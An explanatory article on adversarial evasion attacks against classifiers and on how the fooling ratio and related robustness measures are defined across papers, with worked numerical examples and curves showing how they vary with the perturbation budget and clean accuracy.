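# The fooling ratio: what it measures about adversarial vulnerability, and how it depends on the attack budget and the test inputs

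## What is an adversarial attack on a classifier?

An adversarial attack is a procedure that alters an input to a trained classifier, usually by very little, so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a typical case from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an image network classifies a picture as a whale, then classifies it as a turtle after a change to the pixels that a person would struggle to see. To measure how vulnerable a classifier is, researchers run an attack on many inputs and count how often it works. The fooling ratio is one such measure.

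Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 studies showing that small edits could get a message past a linear spam filter. In 2013, two groups independently found a general gradient-based method for attacking neural networks, and most later attacks build on it. NIST classes all of these as evasion attacks, which happen after training and change only the input. Tampering with the training data is a separate category called poisoning.

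### Scores, classes and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a list of scores, one for each class. For a grey-scale image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels, so a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 features, and a digit classifier returns ten scores. In most networks, a final operation called softmax rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which is why people read them as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*).

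Reducing the scores to a predicted class discards information. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same prediction as scores of 0.99 and 0.01, although a small change to the first pair would change the prediction. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. It is a line or curve when inputs have two features and a surface when they have three. With 784 features it can't be pictured, but it still separates inputs assigned to different classes. An attack succeeds when it moves an input across the boundary.

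### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation is the alteration itself, the new input minus the old one. Suppose an input has three features, (0.2, 0.7, 0.9), and an attack turns it into (0.5, 0.7, 0.5). The perturbation is then (0.3, 0, −0.4). How large is that? There are three common answers, each of them a norm, meaning a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, ignoring its sign. Here it is 0.4.
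- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of features that changed at all, so 2.

Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. Brightening every pixel of the 784-pixel digit by 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ0 norm of 784. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three norms, so it is the larger change by the ℓ∞ norm but the smaller one by the other two. Carlini and Wagner use all three and decline to say which is best, since none of them matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. A statement that an attack used "small" perturbations therefore means little without the norm and the limit, which is usually written ε.

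### Boundary distance

An input's boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its predicted class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure this distance with the ℓ2 norm and call it the robustness of the classifier at that input.

A simple classifier with two features and two classes, A and B, can be drawn on a graph with feature 1 (x₁) on the horizontal axis and feature 2 (x₂) on the vertical axis. Its decision boundary is the straight line from (4, 0) to (0, 3), with A below the line and B above it. B's score minus A's score (before any softmax) is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12. At the point (1, 1), this difference is −5, so the classifier predicts A. The shortest path from that point to the boundary is perpendicular to the line and meets it at (1.6, 1.8), exactly 1 unit away. The general formula for the distance to a straight boundary gives the same answer by dividing the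 size of the score difference, 5, by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is also 5.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the region growing around the dot is a square rather than a circle, because both features may move by the full amount at once. The square's corner touches the line when each feature has risen by 5/7, or about 0.71, so that is the distance under this norm. The divisor, 7, is the sum of the weights, 3 + 4.

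That sum largely explains why image classifiers are so easy to attack, since many tiny changes add up when they all push the same way. If 784 pixels had weights averaging 3.5, as the two features here do, the divisor would be 2,744 rather than 7, and a well-chosen shift of less than 0.002 per pixel would close the same gap of 5. Real networks are not linear, but Carlini and Wagner say it appears correct that they behave roughly linearly over short distances and are vulnerable for that reason.

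No formula gives the distance to a curved boundary, so the DeepFool attack approximates it. DeepFool treats the boundary as straight near the current point, moves to where that straight boundary would be, and repeats until the class changes. With more than two classes, it moves towards whichever boundary looks nearest. It is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so the length of the perturbation it finds is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on a large collection of photographs, the perturbation's ℓ2 length averaged only about 0.2 per cent of the image's. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, it averaged about 20 per cent.

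### Climbing the loss

Most attacks, like training, use a loss function, L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct class is y. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct class, so it is near zero when that score is close to 1 and grows as the score falls towards 0. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed inputs, while an attack holds θ fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss.

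The gradient of the loss with respect to the input says how to do this. It is a list with one number per feature, giving how fast the loss would rise if that feature increased slightly. The quickest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step: it moves every feature by ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

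x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

Here x(t) is the input after t steps, starting from the original or from a random point close to it. The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient just described. The sign function keeps only its direction, +1 or −1 for each feature, and α is the length of a step. Π is the projection, which takes any point that has strayed outside the allowed region and moves it to the nearest point inside. When the limit is an ℓ∞ norm of ε, projecting just means clipping: a feature that began at 0.5 with ε = 0.1 can never leave the range from 0.4 to 0.6. (The name says descent although the loss goes up. Going up on the loss is the same as going down on its negative.)

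In the graph-paper example, the point (1, 1) belongs to class A, and the loss rises as either feature increases, so each step increases both features. With α = 0.2, the attack moves the point to (1.2, 1.2), (1.4, 1.4), (1.6, 1.6) and (1.8, 1.8). The score difference rises from −5 to −3.6, −2.2, −0.8 and finally +0.6, so the predicted class changes to B on the fourth step. The attack succeeds if ε is 0.8. If ε is 0.5, the projection stops both features at 1.5, where the score difference is −1.5, and the attack fails however many steps it takes. The attack can succeed only if ε is greater than the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, about 0.71.

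If the decision boundary were straight, a single large step would work as well as many small ones. Repeated steps help on real networks because the gradient changes direction from place to place, so a long step based on the gradient at the starting point can miss. A successful attack proves that a class-changing perturbation exists within the limit, but even an attack with many steps can miss one, so a failed attack does not prove that none exists.

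The example also shows two ways of posing the problem. Projected gradient descent searches for any class change within a fixed limit ε, while DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Carlini and Wagner's attacks also search for the smallest perturbation, but they aim at a particular wrong class (a targeted attack), whereas DeepFool accepts any other class (an untargeted attack).

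### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes access to the network's parameters, which are needed to compute the gradient. An attack that uses the target model's own parameters and gradients is called a white-box attack. Assuming this much access is generous to the attacker, but NIST explains that the aim is to test a system against the worst case. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising anything.

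An attacker without the model's parameters can query the model repeatedly and observe how its output changes. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the resulting inputs on the target. This works surprisingly often, probably because models trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries. Transfer attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the target, and they go by different names. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, compute perturbations on one network and try them on others with the same architecture and training data but different random starting parameters. They call this a grey-box attack, though it is also a transfer attack in the sense used here, with an attacker who knows a great deal about the target.

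The attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for one fixed pattern that would change the predicted class of most images when added to any of them. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change an image's class, the algorithm makes the smallest change to the pattern that would move that image across the decision boundary, then projects the pattern back inside the size limit. It repeats this process over the whole set until the pattern changes the predicted class of a large enough share of the images.

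Universal perturbations computed from 10,000 images changed the predicted class of between 78 and 94 per cent of 50,000 other images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. No pixel could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Once a universal pattern has been computed, attacking another image only requires adding the pattern to it. But the best perturbations made separately for each image under the same limit must change at least as many predictions, since the universal pattern is always one of the options.

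### Attacks without an attacker

Particle physicists also use these methods, although nobody is tampering with the collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the proton accelerator at CERN. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) treats each event, the record of one collision, as one input whose features are measured quantities such as energies, momenta and directions. Many of these features describe jets, which are showers of hadrons (particles built from quarks) that originate from a quark or a gluon (CERN Open Data, *Jet*). The classifier usually separates signal, the events from the process under study, from background, the similar-looking events from other processes. A typical task is to tell collisions that produced a pair of top quarks from collisions that produced a pair of W bosons.

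Real collisions come without labels, so physicists train the classifier on simulated ones, for which the underlying process is known. If the simulation is slightly wrong, the classifier may come to depend on patterns that do not exist in nature, and Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) warn in *MiniFool* that the resulting loss of performance on real data could go unrecognised. Such errors belong to systematic uncertainty, the possible error in a measurement that, unlike statistical uncertainty, does not shrink with more data. Physicists estimate it partly by comparing one simulation with another, but this can miss what both simulations leave out. ATLAS Open Data's *Setting Uncertainties*, a guide from one of the collider's experiments, uses the analogy of simulating a highway once with cars only and once with cars and motorcycles. Comparing the two would not show the effect of trucks, which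 are missing from both.

An adversarial attack can be used to search for simulation errors that would change a classifier's output. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) run projected gradient descent on simulated events, but they replace the single limit ε with a separate limit for each feature, set at a fixed number of standard deviations of its measurement uncertainty. If the uncertainty on a jet's momentum is 5 per cent and the limit is one standard deviation, a momentum of 60 units may move anywhere between 57 and 63. When a shift within those limits flips an event from signal to background, a simulation error of the same size and direction would flip it too. The attack cannot establish whether the simulation contains any such error, so the researchers treat their results as a route to an upper bound on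 the uncertainty, not as an estimate of its likely size.

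## What exactly does the fooling ratio count?

The term became common through work on universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that change the predicted class of most images. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how well such a pattern worked by what they called the *fooling ratio*, the proportion of images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. The definition doesn't use the correct label. If a network mistakes a whale for a submarine, and after the attack mistakes it for a turtle, the image counts as fooled even though the original prediction was also wrong.

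Papers on universal perturbations have kept this definition. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes it as the most widely adopted measure in that field, and *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) and *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) use the same formula. But the name has also been used in other ways. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, applied it to attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) used it for the share of images a universal perturbation is required to fool, rather than the share it actually fools. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, uses a different denominator, counting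 only images the classifier got right at first. It cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the name "fooling rate" but traces the measure to what Goodfellow and colleagues called the error rate in 2015.

### Three fractions

In the formulas below, x is an original input, x′ is the same input after the attack, y is the correct class, f is the classifier and N is the number of inputs tested.

- Label-change rate: L = (number of inputs with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) ÷ N
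- Fooling ratio in the strict sense: F = (number with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (number with f(x) = y)
- Error rate after the attack: E = (number with f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ N

From this point "fooling ratio" means F, unless a sentence says otherwise.

The particle physics papers define the fooling ratio differently, although they come from largely the same group of researchers in Bonn and Aachen. In 2025 Flek and colleagues introduced the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack, which replaces some of an event's feature values with random draws from the values found across the dataset. They counted previously correct inputs that the classifier got wrong after the attack, which is F. A year later Bechtle and colleagues gave the formula for L, with N as the total number of events, and in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics* Flek and colleagues defined the fooling ratio in words that also amount to L.

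The formula in *AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020), a paper on image recognition, could mean either L or E. It compares the label after the attack with t_c and divides by the number of images in the test set. Next to the formula, the paper defines t_c as the label the network predicted for the original image, which gives L. Earlier in the paper, t_c is the true label, which would give E. The discussion of the results fits E better, because it explains the high ratios on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, by the network's moderate accuracy. That accuracy was 72.3 per cent, so an attack that did nothing would score 27.7 per cent on E and zero on L. The choice of reading makes a difference of a few points to the paper's figures. The fast gradient sign method has a ratio of 88.55 per cent; if this is E, and no wrong answer became right, then F is about 84 per cent.

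The success rule in *AdvFoolGen* changes again for defended networks. The attack produces visibly altered pictures, so Ding and colleagues retrained a ten-class network with an eleventh class for such pictures, and counted as a success every altered picture that the network did not put in that class. An altered picture of a cat that the network still classifies as a cat therefore counts as a success. They report success rates of 27.3 to 58.1 per cent for their own attack after retraining and under 10 per cent for five older attacks, but the comparison is hard to interpret because only their own attack faced a network with the extra class.

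### Attack success rate and evasion rate

"Attack success rate" is the more common name outside work on universal perturbations, and it usually means F. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of inputs initially classified correctly. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about video with sound, does the same, on the grounds that a model's ordinary mistakes would otherwise inflate the attack's score.

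The name doesn't guarantee a particular definition, though. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) defines untargeted success as the probability that the classifier assigns an attacked scene to any class but the true one. That probability is E. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides successes by all samples and describes the result as robust accuracy seen from the attacker's side. This description is right only if images the classifier already got wrong count as successes. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks that work without the model's parameters, notes that papers define a successful adversarial example differently, depending on which limits the attack has to respect.

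"Evasion rate" is used mainly in security work, where it usually means the share of malicious inputs, such as malware files or phishing pages, that get past a detector after alteration. It covers only the malicious class, so a harmless file that the detector starts to flag would count towards L or F but not towards an evasion rate. As with the other names, the reader has to check whether the total includes malicious inputs that the detector would have missed without alteration.

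### A thousand inputs

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right. An attack flips 90 of those to a wrong class and leaves 810 right. Of the 100 inputs the classifier originally got wrong, the attack changes the predicted labels of 60, moving 40 to the right class and 20 to a different wrong class. The other 40 keep their original predicted labels.

| Measure | Count | Value | Question it answers |
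|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, A | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | How often is the classifier right when nobody interferes? |
| Fooling ratio, F | 90 of 900 | 10% | How often does the attack spoil a correct answer? |
| Label-change rate, L | 150 of 1,000 | 15% | How often does the attack change the answer, right or wrong? |
| Robust accuracy, R | 810 of 1,000 | 81% | How often is the classifier right both before and after the attack? |
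| Accuracy after the attack | 850 of 1,000 | 85% | How many of the altered inputs does the classifier get right? |

The error rate after the attack, E, is also 15 per cent, but this is a coincidence. The 150 inputs counted in L include the 40 that became right, while the 150 counted in E include a different 40 that were already wrong and kept the same label.

Real attacks can produce repaired inputs like those 40. In the MiniFool study, Flek and colleagues attacked a handwritten 9 that a network had misread as an 8. The attack was designed only to move the network away from 8, but the network then correctly classified the digit as a 9, with a score of 83 per cent. They then attacked about 200 misread digits and 200 correctly read ones at increasing strength, and the scores fell much faster for the misread digits. We would expect this if wrong answers tend to lie closer to a decision boundary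 than right ones, and it suggests that change rates of 60 per cent among wrong inputs and 10 per cent among right ones are plausible.

When classes differ in size and difficulty, even F can depend on whether it is computed over all inputs together or averaged across classes. *SAIPAS* computes it for each class and then averages the results. Suppose an attack flips 10 per cent of the 900 correctly classified inputs in one class and 50 per cent of the 100 in another. Pooling the inputs gives 140 out of 1,000, or 14 per cent, while averaging the two classes gives 30 per cent.

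### Converting between robust accuracy and the fooling ratio

Many papers report clean accuracy and robust accuracy but no fooling ratio. The conversion takes one step. Out of N inputs, AN are right at first and RN are still right after the attack, so the attack has spoiled AN − RN of them. Dividing by the AN that were right at first gives

F = (A − R) ÷ A = 1 − R/A.

In the example, 1 − 0.81/0.90 = 0.10. If clean accuracy is 100 per cent, the formula reduces to F = 1 − R, the special case that *RobustBlack* (2024) gives.

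The conversion assumes that R counts only inputs that were classified correctly both before and after the attack, and that A and R come from the same test inputs. Using overall accuracy after the attack as R gives 1 − 0.85/0.90, or 5.6 per cent, a little over half the true figure, because the 40 repaired inputs cancel 40 of the 90 spoiled ones. The standard definition of robust accuracy excludes the repaired inputs. As *RobustBlack* states it, an input counts only if the classifier is right for every permitted perturbation, including no change at all. An evaluator who runs an attack on the whole test set and measures accuracy on the perturbed inputs may get a different figure.

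(Since an attack can miss a perturbation that exists, values of R measured by running one are upper bounds, and the F computed from them is a lower bound.)

Other performance measures can hide the same cancellation. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, Flek and colleagues tabulate signal efficiency, the share of signal events the classifier keeps, at a fixed rate of background rejection. For the network that separates top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs, signal efficiency fell from 0.600 to 0.580 under attack. This is a net change, because signal events that the attack pushed into the selection offset some of those it pushed out, so the fooling ratio can't be calculated from the two efficiencies.

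### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

A classifier can have a higher fooling ratio than another and still be right more often under attack. For example, two classifiers, P and Q, are tested on the same 1,000 inputs. P has a clean accuracy of 95 per cent and a robust accuracy of 70 per cent, while Q has 80 and 64 per cent. P loses 250 of its 950 correct answers, a fooling ratio of 26.3 per cent. Q loses 160 of its 800, a fooling ratio of 20 per cent. Under attack, P is still right on 700 inputs and Q on 640.

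P is the better classifier to deploy where attacks are likely, because it gives more correct answers both with and without the attack. The fooling ratio suits the narrower question of how reliably a correct answer survives the attack. *RobustBlack* prefers the success rate for a similar reason. Robust accuracy mixes a model's initial performance with its resistance to attack, and a researcher comparing attacks or defences may want to measure only the resistance.

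One problem with that reasoning is that a classifier assigning every input to the same class has a fooling ratio of zero, because no perturbation can change its answer. With ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10 per cent. Dividing by A removes the penalty for initial errors and means that each classifier is tested on different inputs. Q's denominator excludes its 200 initial errors, which are probably among the harder inputs, and many of those inputs are in P's denominator. If two classifiers have the same clean accuracy, the problem disappears, since a higher R then always means a lower F. Otherwise, a fooling ratio should be reported with the clean accuracy.

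### Is the measure independent of accuracy?

Flek and colleagues write in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics* that their fooling ratio, which is the label-change rate L, is independent of the classifier's overall accuracy. This is true of the formula, which compares two predictions without using the correct class. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore have very different values of L, and a classifier that always gives the same answer has an L of zero however often that answer is right.

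It doesn't follow that accuracy has no effect on the number. Let G be the share of initially wrong inputs whose predicted class changes. Then

L = A·F + (1 − A)·G.

With the example's values, L = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.15. If F stays at 10 per cent and G at 60 per cent, L is 10.5 per cent when A is 99 per cent and 25 per cent when A is 70 per cent. The label-change rate would be independent of accuracy only if correctly and incorrectly classified inputs changed label equally often, and the MiniFool digits suggest that they don't.

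The direction of the effect depends on how the attack works. DeepFool and the universal-perturbation algorithm push an input away from whatever class the network currently predicts, so they change wrong answers as readily as right ones. The attack in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics* raises the loss on the true label. With only two classes, signal and background, that pushes a misclassified event deeper into the wrong class, so its label is unlikely to change. G is then close to zero and L is roughly A·F, so a less accurate classifier gets a lower label-change rate for the same F. If F is 10 per cent, L is about 9 per cent at A = 90 per cent and 7 per cent at A = 70 per cent.

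L also has an upper limit, because an attack that flips only correct answers can't change more labels than there were correct answers. Bechtle and colleagues, whose attack also uses the true labels on two-class tasks, report an average ratio of 0.89 for a classifier that picks out Higgs boson events. If none of the initially wrong events changed class, the classifier must have been right at least 89 per cent of the time before the attack. If its accuracy was lower, the ratio includes some wrong answers that the attack corrected, since with two classes a wrong answer becomes correct when it changes.

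Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, distinguish between adversarial examples that change the prediction and those that produce a class other than the original's true one, which is also the difference between L and E. They add a third kind, in which the prediction is wrong for the altered input itself, to allow for alterations large enough to turn, say, a 3 into an 8. They argue that the definitions nearly coincide in practice, because classifiers are usually accurate and small perturbations rarely change what an image shows.

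For accurate classifiers that is fair. The equation above gives L − F = (1 − A)(G − F), so the gap between the label-change rate and the fooling ratio cannot exceed the clean error rate, 1 − A. With an accuracy of 99 per cent, the gap is at most one percentage point. But Flek and colleagues report fooling ratios of 2 to 3 per cent, and one point is half of a 2 per cent ratio. Their classifiers also fall some way short of 99 per cent accuracy. Their three networks score 0.842, 0.704 and 0.668 for area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For tasks this difficult, the choice of denominator could matter a good deal.

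A simple way to avoid the problem is to test only on inputs the classifier gets right. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, define their fooling rate by the formula for L but run every attack on 10,000 correctly classified images. A is then 1 for the inputs tested, and L, F and E are equal.

### Top-1, top-5 and chosen targets

Everything so far has used only the highest-scoring class, the top-1 prediction. Image recognition with many classes often uses a more lenient rule, top-5, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. The network that Ding and colleagues attacked on TinyImageNet had a top-1 accuracy of 72.3 per cent and a top-5 accuracy of 91.2 per cent. Top-5 makes the attack harder because the attacker must push the original class out of the five highest scores, not just out of first place.

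Mopuri and colleagues generalize the fooling rate to any rank K. An attack succeeds at rank K only if the class predicted before the attack is no longer among the K highest-scoring classes afterwards, so K = 1 gives the ordinary rate. Across their 10,000 images, DeepFool never pushed the original class below third place, and in almost all cases it only swapped the top two classes, so its rate at K = 5 was zero. DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, whereas projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss and pushes the original class much further down. The area under the curve of rate against K, which averages the rate over ranks, was between 0.68 and 0.83 for projected gradient descent, depending on the network, and 0.02 for DeepFool.

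Ding and colleagues, however, report a top-5 fooling ratio of 83.77 per cent for DeepFool. They used a different network and dataset, and their formula covers only the top-1 case, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the counting rule.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the input ends up in the class the attacker chose. For inputs that don't start out in that class, every targeted success is also a change of class, so a given attack's targeted rate can't exceed its untargeted rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a chosen class takes only a modestly larger perturbation than forcing any change, and that the difference shrinks as image resolution rises. In a two-class task, there is no difference for correctly classified inputs, because there is only one wrong class.

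A targeted fooling ratio can include inputs that were already in the target class before the attack. The 2021 survey of universal attacks defines the ratio as the probability that an altered input is classified as the target class, whatever its original class. If a test set has ten equally common classes and the classifier is reasonably accurate, about 10 per cent of the inputs are already in the target class, so a perturbation of zero would score about 10 per cent. Leaving those inputs out of the test removes the problem. Some papers also confuse reaching the target class with any change of label. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes its fooling ratio as the proportion of images whose labels change, and in the next sentence as a measure of misclassification into the target category. An image that moves from "cat" to "dog" when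 the attacker wanted "truck" counts as a success under the first description but not the second.

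## How does the fooling ratio change with the size of the perturbation?

A larger permitted perturbation gives an attack more room, so the fooling ratio rises with ε. How fast it rises depends on how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary. A perfect attack, one that never misses a class-changing perturbation within the limit, succeeds on every input whose boundary distance is at most ε and on no others. Its fooling ratio is therefore

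F(ε) = (number of correctly classified inputs with boundary distance at most ε) ÷ (number of correctly classified inputs).

Suppose a classifier gets five inputs right, and their boundary distances are 0.3, 0.7, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6. Then F is 20 per cent at ε = 0.5, 40 per cent at 1 and 80 per cent at 2.

A function that gives the share of a population at or below each value is a cumulative distribution, and F(ε) is the cumulative distribution of boundary distance among correctly classified inputs. It starts at zero, since a perturbation of size zero changes nothing. It never falls, since a larger limit still permits everything that a smaller one did. A single reported ratio is one point on this curve and leaves the rest wide open. If a study reports 14 per cent at ε = 1, the ratio at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 14 per cent, and the ratio at 2 anything from 14 to 100. (Real attacks miss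 some perturbations, so a measured curve lies on or below the true one.)

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined *adversarial frequency*, which is nearly the same quantity but has all inputs in the denominator. Later papers plot related curves, which differ in how they treat inputs misclassified before any perturbation. The *robustness curve* of Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, counts those inputs as failures, so it starts at the clean error rate. Their *margin curve* is the label-change rate under a perfect attack and starts at zero. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robust accuracy, which starts at the clean accuracy and falls. If R(ε) is the robust accuracy at size ε, the fooling ratio is F(ε) = 1 − R(ε)/R(0), which applies the earlier conversion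 at every point of the curve.

### A worked example

Boundary distances in real networks follow no simple formula, so this example uses an invented classifier, S, to keep the arithmetic easy. Each input has a signed boundary distance, which is positive if S classifies the input correctly and negative if it doesn't. These distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

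Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. S is wrong on a share Φ(−2) of inputs, or 2.3 per cent, so its clean accuracy is 97.7 per cent. A perfect attack spoils the inputs whose signed distance lies between 0 and ε, which gives

F(ε) = [Φ(ε − 2) − Φ(−2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(−2)].

At ε = 1, the fooling ratio is (0.159 − 0.023) ÷ 0.977, or 13.9 per cent. The same calculation gives 0.6 per cent at ε = 0.1, 4.5 per cent at ε = 0.5 and 48.8 per cent at ε = 2.

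In this example, the fooling ratio grows much faster than the perturbation between ε = 0.1 and ε = 2. Scaling up the 0.6 per cent measured at 0.1 in proportion would predict 12 per cent at 2, about a quarter of the true figure. Few inputs lie close to the boundary and many lie about 2 away from it, so the curve is shallow at first, steepest near 2, and flat again as it approaches 100 per cent. A low ratio at a small ε may mean only that most inputs are farther than ε from the boundary.

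### Curves that cross

Suppose a second classifier, T, has signed distances with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its inputs lie closer to the boundary on average than those of S, but very few lie extremely close, and its clean accuracy is 99.9 per cent. Which classifier is safer depends on ε. At ε = 0.5, T has a fooling ratio of 2.1 per cent, about half of S's 4.5 per cent, but at ε = 2 its ratio is 84.1 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for S.

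The two fooling ratio curves cross at about ε = 0.91, where both ratios are 11.8 per cent. The robust accuracies cross at ε = 1 because T gets more unperturbed inputs right. Between 0.91 and 1, T has the higher fooling ratio but is still right more often.

At the crossing point, ε = 0.91, the same share of inputs is at risk for both classifiers, but S's vulnerable inputs can be fooled with smaller perturbations on average. Bastani and colleagues propose a second statistic, adversarial severity, which is the average distance to the boundary among inputs that lie within ε of it. For correctly classified inputs at this ε, the average is 0.56 for S and 0.67 for T.

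Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give a more extreme example. Two classifiers separate some toy data perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a squiggly one. At a certain perturbation size, a perfect attack fools the first classifier on half of the inputs and the second on none. At twice that size, it still fools the first on half, but fools the second on all of them. They also prove that, for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every size on one list and the second has the lower error at every size on the other. The proof needs only one feature and two simple cut-offs.

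That theorem does not imply that trained networks behave this way, so Risse and colleagues also tested five small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks shared an architecture but were trained differently. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified under attack, including those it misclassified without an attack. Perturbation sizes are ℓ∞ limits.

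| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and second to last at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use sizes in this range, so a paper that tested only one of these three could have recommended a different method.

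The ranking of larger and newer networks also depends on the perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues evaluated 20 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. As the ℓ2 limit varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. One of them, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, has a robust accuracy of 70.3 per cent at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, compared with 58.9 per cent for another trained against three norms at once. At larger limits, the second network has the higher robust accuracy.

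Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking, but Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair swap order beyond the usual perturbation size. Most of the ℓ∞ reordering therefore probably happens at smaller perturbations, where differences in clean accuracy still have a large effect.

Training can also change the slope of the curve near the perturbation size that evaluators will use. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. They suspect overfitting, in which training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough that many inputs lie slightly more than 0.1 away from it. If so, a test at exactly 0.1 would miss how many more inputs a slightly larger perturbation could fool the network on.

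*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* both recommend plotting the whole curve. But when Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single size and only five examined many sizes. This is partly because plotting the curve takes more computation when an attack has a fixed limit, since it needs a separate run for each ε or a search over sizes for each input. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, such as DeepFool, returns one distance per input, and sorting those distances produces the whole curve from a single run.

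### One number for a whole curve

Since a single ε can mislead, an alternative is to report the area under the robust accuracy curve. This area equals the average boundary distance over all inputs, counting those the classifier already gets wrong as zero. It is 2.01 for S and 1.50 for T.

Scionis and colleagues rank networks by this area, expressed as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical network that matches the best real network in their pool on each image. The two CIFAR-10 networks that were 11 points apart at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 score 59.5 and 60.4 per cent, and the higher score belongs to the one that did worse at that limit.

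The area gives weight to perturbation sizes that may never matter. S scores better on area although T has the higher robust accuracy at every size below 1. If the perturbations a classifier faces in use never exceed 0.5, T is the better choice. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a network is strong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that the area depends on clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare models whose clean accuracies differ.

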